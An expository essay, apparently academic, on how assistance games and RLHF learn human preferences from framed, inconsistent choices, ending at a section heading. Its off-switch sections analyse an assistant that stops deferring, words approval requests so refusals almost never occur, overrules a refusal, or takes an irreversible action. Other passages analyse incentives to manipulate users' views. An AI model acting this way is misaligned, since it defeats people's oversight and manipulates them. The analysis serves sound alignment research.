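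The assistant also needs to see the same choice in more than one frame. If every question about a pair of options has the same wording, recording that wording cannot show how the person would have answered a different one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point about the ratings that developers use to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argue that a dataset can be tested for framing effects only if it contains equivalent items with different wording. Without such items, a model of the raters' preferences may learn the effects of wording along with, or instead of, what the raters value.

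They also show that inconsistent raters can change a dataset's conclusions. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency has many causes, so these results don't measure the effect of wording, but they are evidence against the idea that inconsistent answers are noise that averages out.

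### How a decoy changes the learned utility

The other available options can mislead the assistant in a similar way. In the Boltzmann choice model, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the gap between their utilities. If adding a decoy changes those odds, an assistant using this model can account for the change only by inferring a different gap.

Suppose a person chooses equally often between a cheap laptop and one that costs $200 more and scores two points higher for quality. A shop then adds a decoy that is worse than the better laptop and costs more. She now picks the better laptop 60% of the time, the cheap one 36% and the decoy 4%. Her odds of choosing the better laptop over the cheap one have risen from 1 to about 1.67, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.51. If the assistant sees both menus equally often and fits one unrestricted score to each laptop, it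 estimates a gap of 0.25. It then predicts that without the decoy she will choose the better laptop 56% of the time, but she actually does so 50% of the time.

If θ consists of weights on features such as price and quality, as it does in many assistance games, the error can carry over to other products. Suppose the assistant already knows that $100 is worth one unit of utility to her. Without the decoy, her even split between the laptops implies that she would pay $100 for a point of quality. If the assistant sees only the menu with the decoy and works from the odds between the same two laptops, it infers that she would pay about $126. It will then buy her a camera whose extra quality costs $115 a point, which she would not have bought.

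Errors of this kind would arise only under the narrow conditions in which decoys work.

### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann model also requires the assistant to know which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the assistant is wrong about those options. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in bright packaging because she does not notice a cheaper, larger pack beside it. The assistant assumes she saw both and infers that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

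For example, suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, that the cheap pack is worth two units more to her than the expensive one or that it is worth two units less. If β = 1 and she saw both packs, her purchase of the expensive one multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by about 7.4. But if she noticed only the expensive pack, she would have bought it under either hypothesis, so the purchase is no evidence for either.

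Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people in four small grid worlds. Each simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, avoiding lava on the way to a goal, and the assistant inferred her reward function from the route. They measured regret, which is the performance the assistant lost by assuming the wrong set instead of knowing the right one. Regret is negative when the wrong assumption happened to help.

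| Best route available to | Routes the assistant assumes she had | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and assistant's assumed set | Too few | 0.04 |
| Person and assistant's assumed set | Too many | −0.04 |
| Person and assistant's assumed set | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Assistant's assumed set only | Too many | 0.228 |
| Assistant's assumed set only | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

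The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong assumption often did no harm. The results for "too few" and "too many" in the top two rows mirror each other because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret if the person would give the same demonstration from either set. The average regret is therefore zero if the two arrangements are equally likely.

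The large average in the last row depends on rare, extreme cases. One of the 24 runs had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for about half of the average. The mechanism is still clear. When the person has only bad routes to choose from and the assistant assumes she had better ones, the route she picks can be the worst of those the assistant thinks she had. The assistant then infers the opposite of what she wants. In one example, a person picked the route with slightly less lava, and the assistant inferred that she wanted lava.

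Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had many options. Their more realistic examples show the limits of this advice. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the assistant assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava. The regret was 0.666. As with the peanuts, the assistant went wrong by assuming the person had considered an option that she had not. Assuming a larger set of options helps only if the person also considered the best option in that set.

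### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Designers can try to correct the assistant's assumptions or change how people answer. More recently, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the scoring rules of a driving game and asked them to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. They aimed to change how participants used their view of what earns points to compare clips, without changing the view itself.

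Learning algorithms usually assume the partial return model, in which people prefer the clip that earns more points. The regret model instead assumes that people judge each clip by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. The two models can make different predictions when luck affects the outcome. For example, a winning lottery ticket earns more than a losing one, but someone who judges by regret may consider buying either ticket a mistake.

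Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one model or the other:

- *Displaying the relevant number.* In an experiment with 124 people, showing each clip's points or regret moved answers significantly towards the corresponding model. This is only a proof of concept, because the software has to know the true reward function to calculate the numbers.
- *Training.* Ten people per group learned to judge clips by one of the two measures. Both groups moved significantly towards their model. When other participants had to apply the training to a new game, only the partial return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret had tired participants out.
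- *Changing the question.* Nine people per group saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift towards its model.

In a version of the game with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move answers towards a third model, based on the points in a clip and the prospects at its end. It moved them significantly towards the regret model instead. The experiments involved so few people that they give only a rough idea of how strongly wording matters, but this result shows that designers can't assume a question will have the effect they intend.

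In most conditions, better conformity helped the learner infer reward functions that led to near-optimal driving more often than those inferred from the control group. The exception was training in partial return, where people followed the training but learning with that model went comparatively badly.

The researchers could check this because they had chosen the reward function and taught it to everyone. In ordinary use, θ is unknown, and a closer fit after training might show only that people had learned to answer as the model predicts. It is also doubtful whether the reworded questions are frames in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. Someone can reasonably think that one path had the better outcome and the other the better decisions, and then the two questions have different correct answers. The assistant would be wrong to record both answers as statements of what that person prefers.

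### The request for approval

In the off-switch game, the assistant proposes an action and the person approves or refuses. The proposal needs some wording and some rule about what happens if she does not reply, so it has a frame of its own. The game leaves this out by making her chance of approval depend only on the action's utility U. A simple way to include the frame is to add a term k to the Boltzmann model:

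π(U) = σ(βU + k).

A positive k makes approval more likely at every level of utility, and a negative k makes it less likely. Rob, the assistant in the hotel example, might write "I'll book this unless you object" or "I won't book this unless you reply". Suppose the first wording has k = 1 and the second k = −1, with β = 0.1 as before. If a hotel is worth −10 to Alice, she approves it 50% of the time with the first wording, 12% with the second and 27% with a neutral question. If Rob ignores the effect of his wording, he will infer from the 50% approval rate that the hotel is worth 0 to her.

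If Rob understands how framing affects Alice's choices, he can choose the wording of his questions. He still aims to maximise Alice's utility, but whether he asks neutrally depends on how confident he already is about her preferences.

| Rob's range for the hotel's utility | Book without asking | Neutral question | Wording that favours yes | Wording that favours no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
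| −10 to 90 | 40 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 38.6 |

When Rob is unsure, he needs Alice's judgement, and slanting the question in either direction makes her answer less useful. When he is confident, he expects most of her refusals to be mistakes, so he does better with wording that prevents them. The more strongly the wording favours yes, the closer the value of asking comes to 40, the value of booking outright.

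This weakens the safeguard of requiring Rob to ask before every booking. If he also controls the wording, a confident Rob will ask in a way that Alice almost never refuses, which complies with the rule but makes her answer nearly irrelevant. The calculation assumes that Rob can predict the effect of his wording and that the wording does not change what the hotel is worth to her. Designers could prevent Rob from doing this by fixing the wording and default themselves, though their choice would also affect how often she approves.

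### When the assistant gains by choosing the frame

Rob's incentive to slant the question depends on his confidence, because his reward is Alice's actual utility. An assistant rewarded for what people say has a more direct incentive to slant it. Suppose it earns a point whenever someone accepts its recommendation in the disease problem. If it recommends the sure programme, describing the outcomes as lives saved rather than deaths raises acceptance from 22% to 72%. If it recommends the gamble, describing them as deaths raises acceptance from 28% to 78%. It can get a majority to accept either programme, and it earns the most by recommending the gamble and describing the outcomes as deaths.

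*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of an assistant's incentives to influence a person. In its model, the person's reward parameter can change from step to step, including through the assistant's actions. The parameter represents her whole cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as beliefs, emotions and the effect of a frame. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal strategy makes her cognitive state develop differently than it would if the assistant did nothing.

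Carroll and colleagues' main example concerns Bob, whom an assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but once it has influenced him, he rates each further one at +100. An assistant that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will influence him if it plans three or more steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent switch between them. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the switch than without it, a long enough planning horizon makes the switch optimal.

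Shorter planning horizons remove some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately and reduces her trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead has more reason to use it than one that plans further. If the person evaluates an action only after the assistant has influenced her, even an assistant that plans one step ahead has an incentive to influence her. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and the answer can flatter them or hide information. A frame also takes effect before the person answers, so limiting how far ahead an assistant plans would not remove its incentive to choose a frame that influences the answer.

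In a true assistance game, the reward depends on θ rather than on the user's approval, so the assistant has no direct incentive to seek it. But if the designer gets information about θ from answers whose framing the assistant controls, the assistant's early estimates can become self-confirming. This can happen if the assistant pools all answers to the disease problem without recording the wording, recommends whichever programme is ahead, and words each recommendation to win acceptance.

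If the assistant's first questions use the two wordings equally often, people choose the sure programme 47% of the time. The assistant then recommends the gamble and describes only deaths, so the rate falls towards 22%. If 60% of its first questions describe lives saved, the rate is 52%. The assistant then recommends the sure programme and describes only lives saved, so the rate rises towards 72%. A small difference in the first batch of questions leads to opposite conclusions about the same people. More answers would only make the assistant more certain, because it has stopped using the wording that would produce evidence against its conclusion.

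## Whether there is a real preference for the learned utility to miss

Calling a learned utility an artifact assumes that there is a real preference it fails to match. A 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler shows how hard it can be to identify that preference. They asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at which of the same sums they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that already owning the mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much. But that does not tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

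Suppose one person would give both answers. An assistant that asks each question equally often and ignores the difference would settle on about $5. She may have a true valuation that the questions distorted, a rough one that leaves the sums between her two answers unranked, or none until someone asked. Each view has defenders, and the $5 estimate is wrong for a different reason under each.

### A coherent utility beneath the biases

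Many behavioural economists assume that people have consistent preferences but that biases make their choices depart from them. In Salant and Rubinstein's model of defaults, for example, each option has the same utility whichever option is the default. On this view, the $5 is an estimation error that a better model of the bias would correct.

The best argument for the view is that some choices are plainly mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, mention American visitors to Britain who are hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. Customers also often fail to choose the cheapest tariff when competing energy suppliers sell an identical product, and even Infante and colleagues, who criticise the general approach, think it reasonable to treat this as a mistake.

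The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls trying to recover the underlying preferences "preference purification". In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a method for cases such as a doctor deciding for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey inconsistently. The doctor fits a model of how people actually choose, with parameters for loss aversion and misjudged probabilities. She then resets those parameters to the values expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to decide.

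In applying this method to the mug, one might assume that people weigh losses about 2.3 times as heavily as gains, which accounts for the gap between $3.12 and $7.12. Removing the extra weight gives a true value of $3.12. One could equally assume that people value things they don't yet own at only 44% of their true value, and correcting for that gives $7.12. Both models fit the answers perfectly, so we cannot tell from the data which one to use.

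### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all her biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. Her behaviour is a policy π, which assigns an action to every situation. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. The assistant already knows all of π, so watching her for longer cannot help.

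Every reward function R is consistent with the human's policy π, because a planner could ignore R and produce π regardless. Without assumptions about the planner, the assistant cannot rule out any R. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half of the largest loss possible.

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The trouble is that some absurd pairs are very simple:

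- She wants nothing, so R is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
- She wants exactly what she does. R is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for all others, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does. R is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for all others, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

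For any pair that fits, applying p to R gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the absurd pairs consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the simplest pair that fits.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) fits the observed behavior, so does (−p, −R), and the two changes of sign add almost nothing to the program's length.

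Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if they are wrong, the reasonable explanation would be at best about as simple as the others.

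In the restaurant cycle, the person always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. She may rank them A-B-C and choose wrongly between A and C, rank them B-C-A and choose wrongly between A and B, or rank them C-A-B and choose wrongly between B and C. Each explanation has her choosing wrongly on one pair, so assuming that she errs as rarely as possible does not identify her ranking. She may also be making no mistakes, and want A when the alternative is B but not when it is C. Calling her choices inconsistent assumes that a restaurant's value to her does not depend on the alternative.

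### Assumptions that would be enough

To infer preferences from behavior, an assistant needs assumptions about what the person wants or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. An ordinary assistance game already makes a strong one, that people choose according to the Boltzmann model. If β is known, each choice rate determines a difference in utility, so the assistant can identify the utilities up to a constant. If people err in ways the model doesn't describe, the assistant identifies the wrong utilities.

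Designers could assume less. If they knew in which situations the person chooses reliably, and that she wants the same things in other situations, the assistant could learn R from her reliable choices and attribute any conflicting choices to error. In the restaurant example, knowing that she errs only when choosing between A and C is enough to infer the ranking A-B-C. Designers could also learn her planner from tasks in which they already know what she wants, such as a game whose scoring they have taught her. They would then have to assume that she makes the same kinds of errors in other tasks.

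Information about how a person decides could also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Seeing whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour would show which goal she had, but only with a further assumption about what each step in her thinking represented.

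People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, which designers might be able to give to an assistant. So their theorem allows that a true reward function exists and can be found, but not from behaviour alone.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have an underlying preference that a learned utility could miss. They argue that preference purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that correcting the shell's errors would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But psychology has no account of how such an agent would form its preferences.

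Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominently displayed. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not determine which is better for him. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye, and his choices depend on the display just as Joe's do. He could force himself to adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but he would have made it up, and we could learn nothing about Joe from it.

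In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions these criticisms and denies that purification needs an inner agent. He argues that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, those facts about the ordinary Joe are evidence that he really prefers fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) extend the example in *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to Hausman. In front of the mirror, Joe thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. He cares about health, small pleasures, resolve and spontaneity, and how he weighs them depends on where he is. Asking him which context best represents his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on the context.

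A defender of purification could drop the claim about hidden reasoning and define purified preferences as those the person would have if her attitudes were consistent. This avoids the psychological objection, but many consistent sets of preferences may be equally close to her inconsistent ones. In the restaurant cycle, for example, any of three equally small changes would make her preferences consistent. Purification therefore works best where something other than consistency identifies the mistake, as with the energy tariffs, where the customer pays more for the same thing.

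### A ranking with gaps

If no repair is better than the others, one option is to leave the preferences unrepaired. Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y only if y is never chosen when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on the menu. For the person with two valuations of the mug, this rule ranks the mug above any sum under $3.12 and below any sum over $7.12, and leaves the sums in between unranked against the mug. The assistant's $5 is then falsely precise, because it sets a cutoff within a range where her choices don't support ranking either the mug or the money higher.

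The rule never ranks an option she chose below another on the same menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. They also prove that their ranking cannot contain a cycle, provided one knows her choices from every finite menu. If it did contain one, she would have to choose something from a menu of all the options in the cycle. But the cycle ranks another option on that menu above the one she chose, and under the rule this means she never chooses the lower-ranked option when the other is available.

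In the three-option example, pairwise choices alone produce a cycle because they leave out the menu of all three. Suppose she chooses A from that menu. She never chooses B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A ranks above B and B above C. Neither A nor C ranks above the other, because she chooses A from the full menu but C when only A and C are available. By this ranking, A is the only acceptable choice from the full menu, but both A and C are acceptable when they are the only two options.

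The rule is less useful in the original example, where she follows the cycle only 80% of the time. She sometimes chooses each option in every pair, so neither is "never chosen" and the rule cannot rank them. The same would happen with someone who had consistent preferences but made random errors. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking approaches the ordinary one as departures from utility maximisation become small, but they measure a departure by how far the chosen option is from the best one. A rare choice of a much worse option therefore counts as a large departure, and an assistant would still need to remove noise before applying the rule.

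In the disease problem, the wording counts as part of the frame. If someone chooses the sure programme when the question describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes deaths, the rule leaves the two programmes unranked. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% chose the sure programme under the first wording and 22% under the second. If each person has a fixed answer to each wording and the two groups are comparable, at least 50% of people would change their answer with the wording, so the rule could rank the programmes for at most half of them, and perhaps for as few as 6%.

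Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, as with the pedestrian who looks the wrong way. Excluding only one wording of the disease problem is harder to justify, because both wordings describe the same outcomes. Asking the person which answer should count adds another choice, and adding choices cannot turn an unranked pair into a ranked one. The Bayesian assistant, by contrast, grows more certain as conflicting answers accumulate.

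Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by a person's choices and take no position on what lies behind them, so they do not claim that a partial ranking exists in her mind. Someone who believes that gaps in the ranking reflect real gaps in her preferences needs a further argument, such as Aumann's doubt that people can rank every pair of options. Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. But mistakes and noise can also produce gaps in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, so a gap is not by itself evidence that the person lacks a preference.

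### Preferences formed when someone asks

The remaining view is that people often construct a preference as they answer. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for ordinary goods.

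Infante and colleagues argue that the psychology of attention is enough to explain such results. Prominent features get more weight, and different questions make different features prominent. Calling one way of distributing attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. If they are right, the person had no valuation of the mug before being asked, so there is nothing for the assistant's $5 estimate to miss.

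Measuring happiness directly does not clearly avoid the problem. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) finds serious conceptual difficulties with proposals that treat well-being as measurable without relying on choices. In practice, people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

However, these results are compatible with people having some preferences. The irrelevant number in Ariely and colleagues' experiment changed how much people would pay, but their choices could still be consistent with one another once the number was fixed. People also prefer a lower price for the same electricity, whatever the wording. Infante and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect context-independent preferences beneath context-dependent choices, which leaves room for such preferences in particular cases.

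### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that even a complete account of someone's preferences would be the wrong target for an AI system. A ranking omits the reasons and values behind it, and a utility function puts values on a common scale even though they may not share one. They also argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

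The example of the person choosing between law and music shows why this proposal is attractive. A good careers adviser would describe both jobs, point out anything she had overlooked and let her decide, without needing to estimate which job she prefers.

A defender of assistance games can answer that θ can represent more than tastes. Hausman defines a preference as a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, which can include her moral values and her concern for others. A utility function based on such comparisons would reflect those values, even if it did not record them separately. But defining preferences this way does not make incomparable options comparable, and Hausman does not claim that the comparisons are always complete.

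The defender can also point out that an assistant with standards still needs to learn what people want. An assistant that builds houses has to find out how high the user wants the walls, whatever its role requires. If it infers the standards themselves from what people say and do, it also has to separate what they endorse from their mistakes. If designers write the standards down, they risk the same mistakes as in specifying a fixed objective, which assistance games were meant to avoid. These are good reasons for an assistant to keep learning preferences, but they do not justify reducing its work to maximising a single utility function.

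### What becomes of "maximise the person's utility"

If a coherent utility underlies a person's choices, the goal is well defined but hard to achieve. Her mug has a true value to her, and the assistant's estimate of it may be off by a definite amount. More answers of the same kind would not correct the error, so designers would have to supply better assumptions about how she makes mistakes.

If her ranking is partial, the assistant's goal is only partly defined. The assistant should choose the mug for her over $2, and $10 over the mug. The goal doesn't favor either the mug or $5, so neither choice is a mistake.

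If she forms a valuation only when asked, there is no utility to maximise beforehand, so the goal is undefined for that choice and gives the assistant no basis for deciding how to ask. If the assistant asks her to choose, she will value the mug at $3.12 and be satisfied with $5. If it gives her the mug first, she will value it at $7.12 and be satisfied to keep it. Either way, the assistant can satisfy the preference that its approach produced.

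The right description may differ from one of a person's choices to another. She can have a definite preference for the cheaper electricity tariff and none between the mug and $5. The assistant cannot tell from her answers about the mug which of the three views is right, because all three are compatible with those answers. It would estimate the mug's value at about $5 in each case, with the same confidence.

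## Whether the assistant still defers once it has settled on an artifact

The deference incentive Δ depends on the assistant's belief about the utility of its proposed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took that belief as given and left misspecified models to later work. An assistant that learns from choices that fit no utility function still forms a belief and calculates Δ from it in the usual way.

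### The restaurant cycle in the off-switch game

As before, the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time, and the assistant has asked about A and B twice as often as about the other pairs. With β = 1, it has inferred that A is 0.244 better than C. Suppose she has a table booked at C. The assistant can move the booking to A at once, leave it alone, or propose the move and abide by her answer.

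Counting C as zero, the move is worth 0.244 according to the assistant. If the assistant is certain of this, it expects her to approve 56% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.56 × 0.244 ≈ 0.137 and

Δ ≈ 0.137 − 0.244 ≈ −0.11.

The assistant therefore moves the booking without asking. She would have refused 80% of the time if asked, but the assistant expects her to refuse only 44% of the time, and it counts each of those refusals as a mistake that leaves her 0.244 worse off.

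Other artifacts have the same effect. The table shows this calculation for examples from earlier sections, with β = 1 and an assistant that is certain of what it has learned.

| What the assistant proposes | Learned gain | Refusals it expects | Actual refusals | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A instead of C, after asking about A and B twice as often | 0.24 | 44% | 80% | −0.11 |
| A instead of C, after never asking about C and A | 2.77 | 6% | 80% | −0.16 |
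| Law with a raise instead of music, which she cannot rank | 0.32 | 42% | 50% | −0.13 |
| The sure programme instead of the gamble, after describing lives saved in 80% of questions | 0.49 | 38% | 28% or 78%, depending on the wording | −0.19 |

A formula by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, shows where the negative sign comes from. It allows any belief about U, whereas the earlier formula required a normal distribution. Let p be the probability that the action is good for her, g its average gain if so, and l its average loss if not. Let r₁ and r₂ be her chances of answering correctly in the two cases. Compared with acting at once, deferring is worth

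(1 − p)·r₂·l − p·(1 − r₁)·g.

The first term is the expected loss her refusals prevent, and the second is the expected gain they block. After 400 answers, the assistant is about 94% sure that A is better than C. It calculates that her refusals would prevent an expected loss of about 0.002 and block an expected gain of about 0.103.

Wängberg and colleagues list inconsistent preferences as one reason a person may decide irrationally. In their model, she then acts as if she were maximising the opposite of her utility function. Under this classification, a refusal that is inconsistent with her other choices cannot express what she wants.

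### How soon the assistant stops asking

An uncertain assistant may still ask. If its belief is normal and centred on 0.244, Δ is positive while the standard deviation is above about 0.70. An assistant that starts with no opinion about the scores reaches that standard deviation after about 20 answers, ten about A and B and five about each of the other pairs. This figure is only typical, because after so few answers chance can put the estimate well above or below 0.244. After 400 answers, the standard deviation is about 0.16 and Δ is about −0.10.

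The assistant would stop asking just as soon if the person really did have a utility function in which A was 0.244 better than C. It would then be right about her, although the difference between A and C would be small. The assistant can't tell from calculating Δ which of these people it is serving.

The assistant also loses evidence when it acts without asking. If it moves her booking without first proposing the change, it never sees the refusal she would have given four times out of five.

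### Ties, false rankings and unsettled beliefs

When the assistant asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting parameter makes the three restaurants equally good. If the assistant is certain of the tie, moving the booking, leaving it alone and asking all have utility zero, so deferring loses nothing. If it is slightly uncertain, the gain from deferring under normal beliefs reduces to σ²·E[π′(U)], which is positive. After 100 questions about each pair, the gain is about 0.007, so even a small penalty for asking would outweigh it.

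An exact tie is unlikely, however, and a very small gap is enough to make Δ negative. After 100 questions about each pair, Δ is negative unless the estimated gap is below about 0.013. To stay below that, A and C can differ by only about one win. Chance typically makes them differ by about eight, which leaves a gap of about 0.1. With a gap of that size, the assistant doesn't ask. It moves the booking if the gap favours A, where Δ is about −0.04, and leaves it alone if the gap favours C.

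As answers accumulate, a gap due to chance shrinks, and so does the estimated loss from deferring. After 10,000 questions about each pair, Δ is typically about −0.005. A designer could then require the assistant to ask, and the assistant would estimate that the person loses almost nothing by it. With the false ranking, however, Δ stays near −0.11 no matter how many answers the assistant collects in the same proportions.

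An assistant whose beliefs never settle can keep deferring, but only while it gives several rankings substantial probability. Suppose it considers only the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with a gap of 1 between neighbours. Moving from C to A is worth +2 under the first ranking and −1 under each of the others. If the three are equally probable, the average is zero, and asking is worth about 0.41. But as explained in an earlier section, such an assistant is usually almost certain of one ranking. When it is certain of A-B-C, Δ is about −0.24. It therefore goes for long periods without asking, and acts on different rankings in different periods.

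### What further questions about A and C do

Suppose a designer makes the assistant ask anyway. Each proposal to move the booking is then another comparison between A and C. After the 400 earlier answers, a refusal lowers A's estimated lead over C by about 0.014, and an approval raises it by about 0.011. If she refuses at her usual rate, C overtakes A after 34 more answers.

By then the assistant prefers the restaurant she usually chooses from that pair, but it has become more wrong about another pair. After 100 more answers about A and C, it ranks C about 0.31 above A and A about 0.31 above B. It now predicts that she will choose B over C 35% of the time, down from 44%, but she actually does so 80% of the time. If she has a booking at B, a confident assistant will move it to C without asking.

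Deferring every time also has a drawback for someone with cyclic preferences. If the assistant proposes B when she is at C, A when she is at B, and C when she is at A, she will approve each proposal four times out of five. She can end up where she started, having paid three cancellation fees. This is a version of what philosophers call a money pump. It gives the assistant a reason to be careful about what it proposes, but no reason to think that A is better for her than C.

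### Misleading answers

Neth argues that the assistant may stop deferring even if its model includes the person's true utility. Take the hotel example again, with Rob's range at −10 to 90. Rob sees a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance that she wouldn't, with an average value of −5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, then deferring is worth

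0.9·(1 − ε)·45 + 0.1·ε·(−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε exceeds 0.5/41, which is the 1.2% given earlier.

A noisy connection might turn Alice's yes into a no, but she might also mislead Rob by lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or by deceiving herself about what she wants. Engineers can fix the connection, but Neth doubts that they can or should make Rob ignore the other possibilities, since Rob would need an accurate model of human psychology for many of its tasks. Rob will book without asking at any error rate above zero, not just 1.2%, if it is confident enough beforehand.

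Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good's theorem shows that an agent that maximises expected utility and is sure to update correctly never avoids free information. Neth points out that deferring differs from learning. An assistant that only learns the human's answer keeps all its options, whereas one that defers gives up the option of acting after a refusal.

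With ε = 2%, deferring is worth 39.7. Suppose Rob instead hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself. If she refuses, Rob calculates a 15.5% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking it is worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ 2.8 on average, so Rob books it anyway. Listening is therefore worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob books whatever she says. So Rob can be willing to learn from Alice and still overrule her.

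The restaurant assistant would do the same. One refusal would lower its estimate of the gap between A and C from 0.244 to about 0.230, and it would move the booking anyway. About 20 refusals in a row would bring that estimate to zero, or about 200 if the assistant had heard ten times as many earlier answers in the same proportions.

Neth also questions whether the assistant will value learning. Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real assistant could only approximate it. An assistant that assigns some probability to updating wrongly can have reason to refuse even free information. This shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it would.

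Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning for not deferring to an unreliable Alice looks fine if Rob started with a reasonable prior, or probability distribution over what she wants, but it can look very bad if the prior was strange. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If people's answers can mislead, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident that people would accept this and expects some of them to answer wrongly, it will go ahead without asking.

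Someone might also object that such failures would be rare. Neth answers that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic, and that people make misleading statements about their own preferences too often for us to assume that failures are rare.

Misspecification makes the problem of the prior worse. The restaurant assistant started with no opinion about the scores, which is a reasonable prior. Its confidence in A came later, from the mix of questions. Whether it defers depends on its belief when it makes the proposal, so a designer who checked only the starting prior would have found nothing wrong.

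### Obedience when the model is wrong

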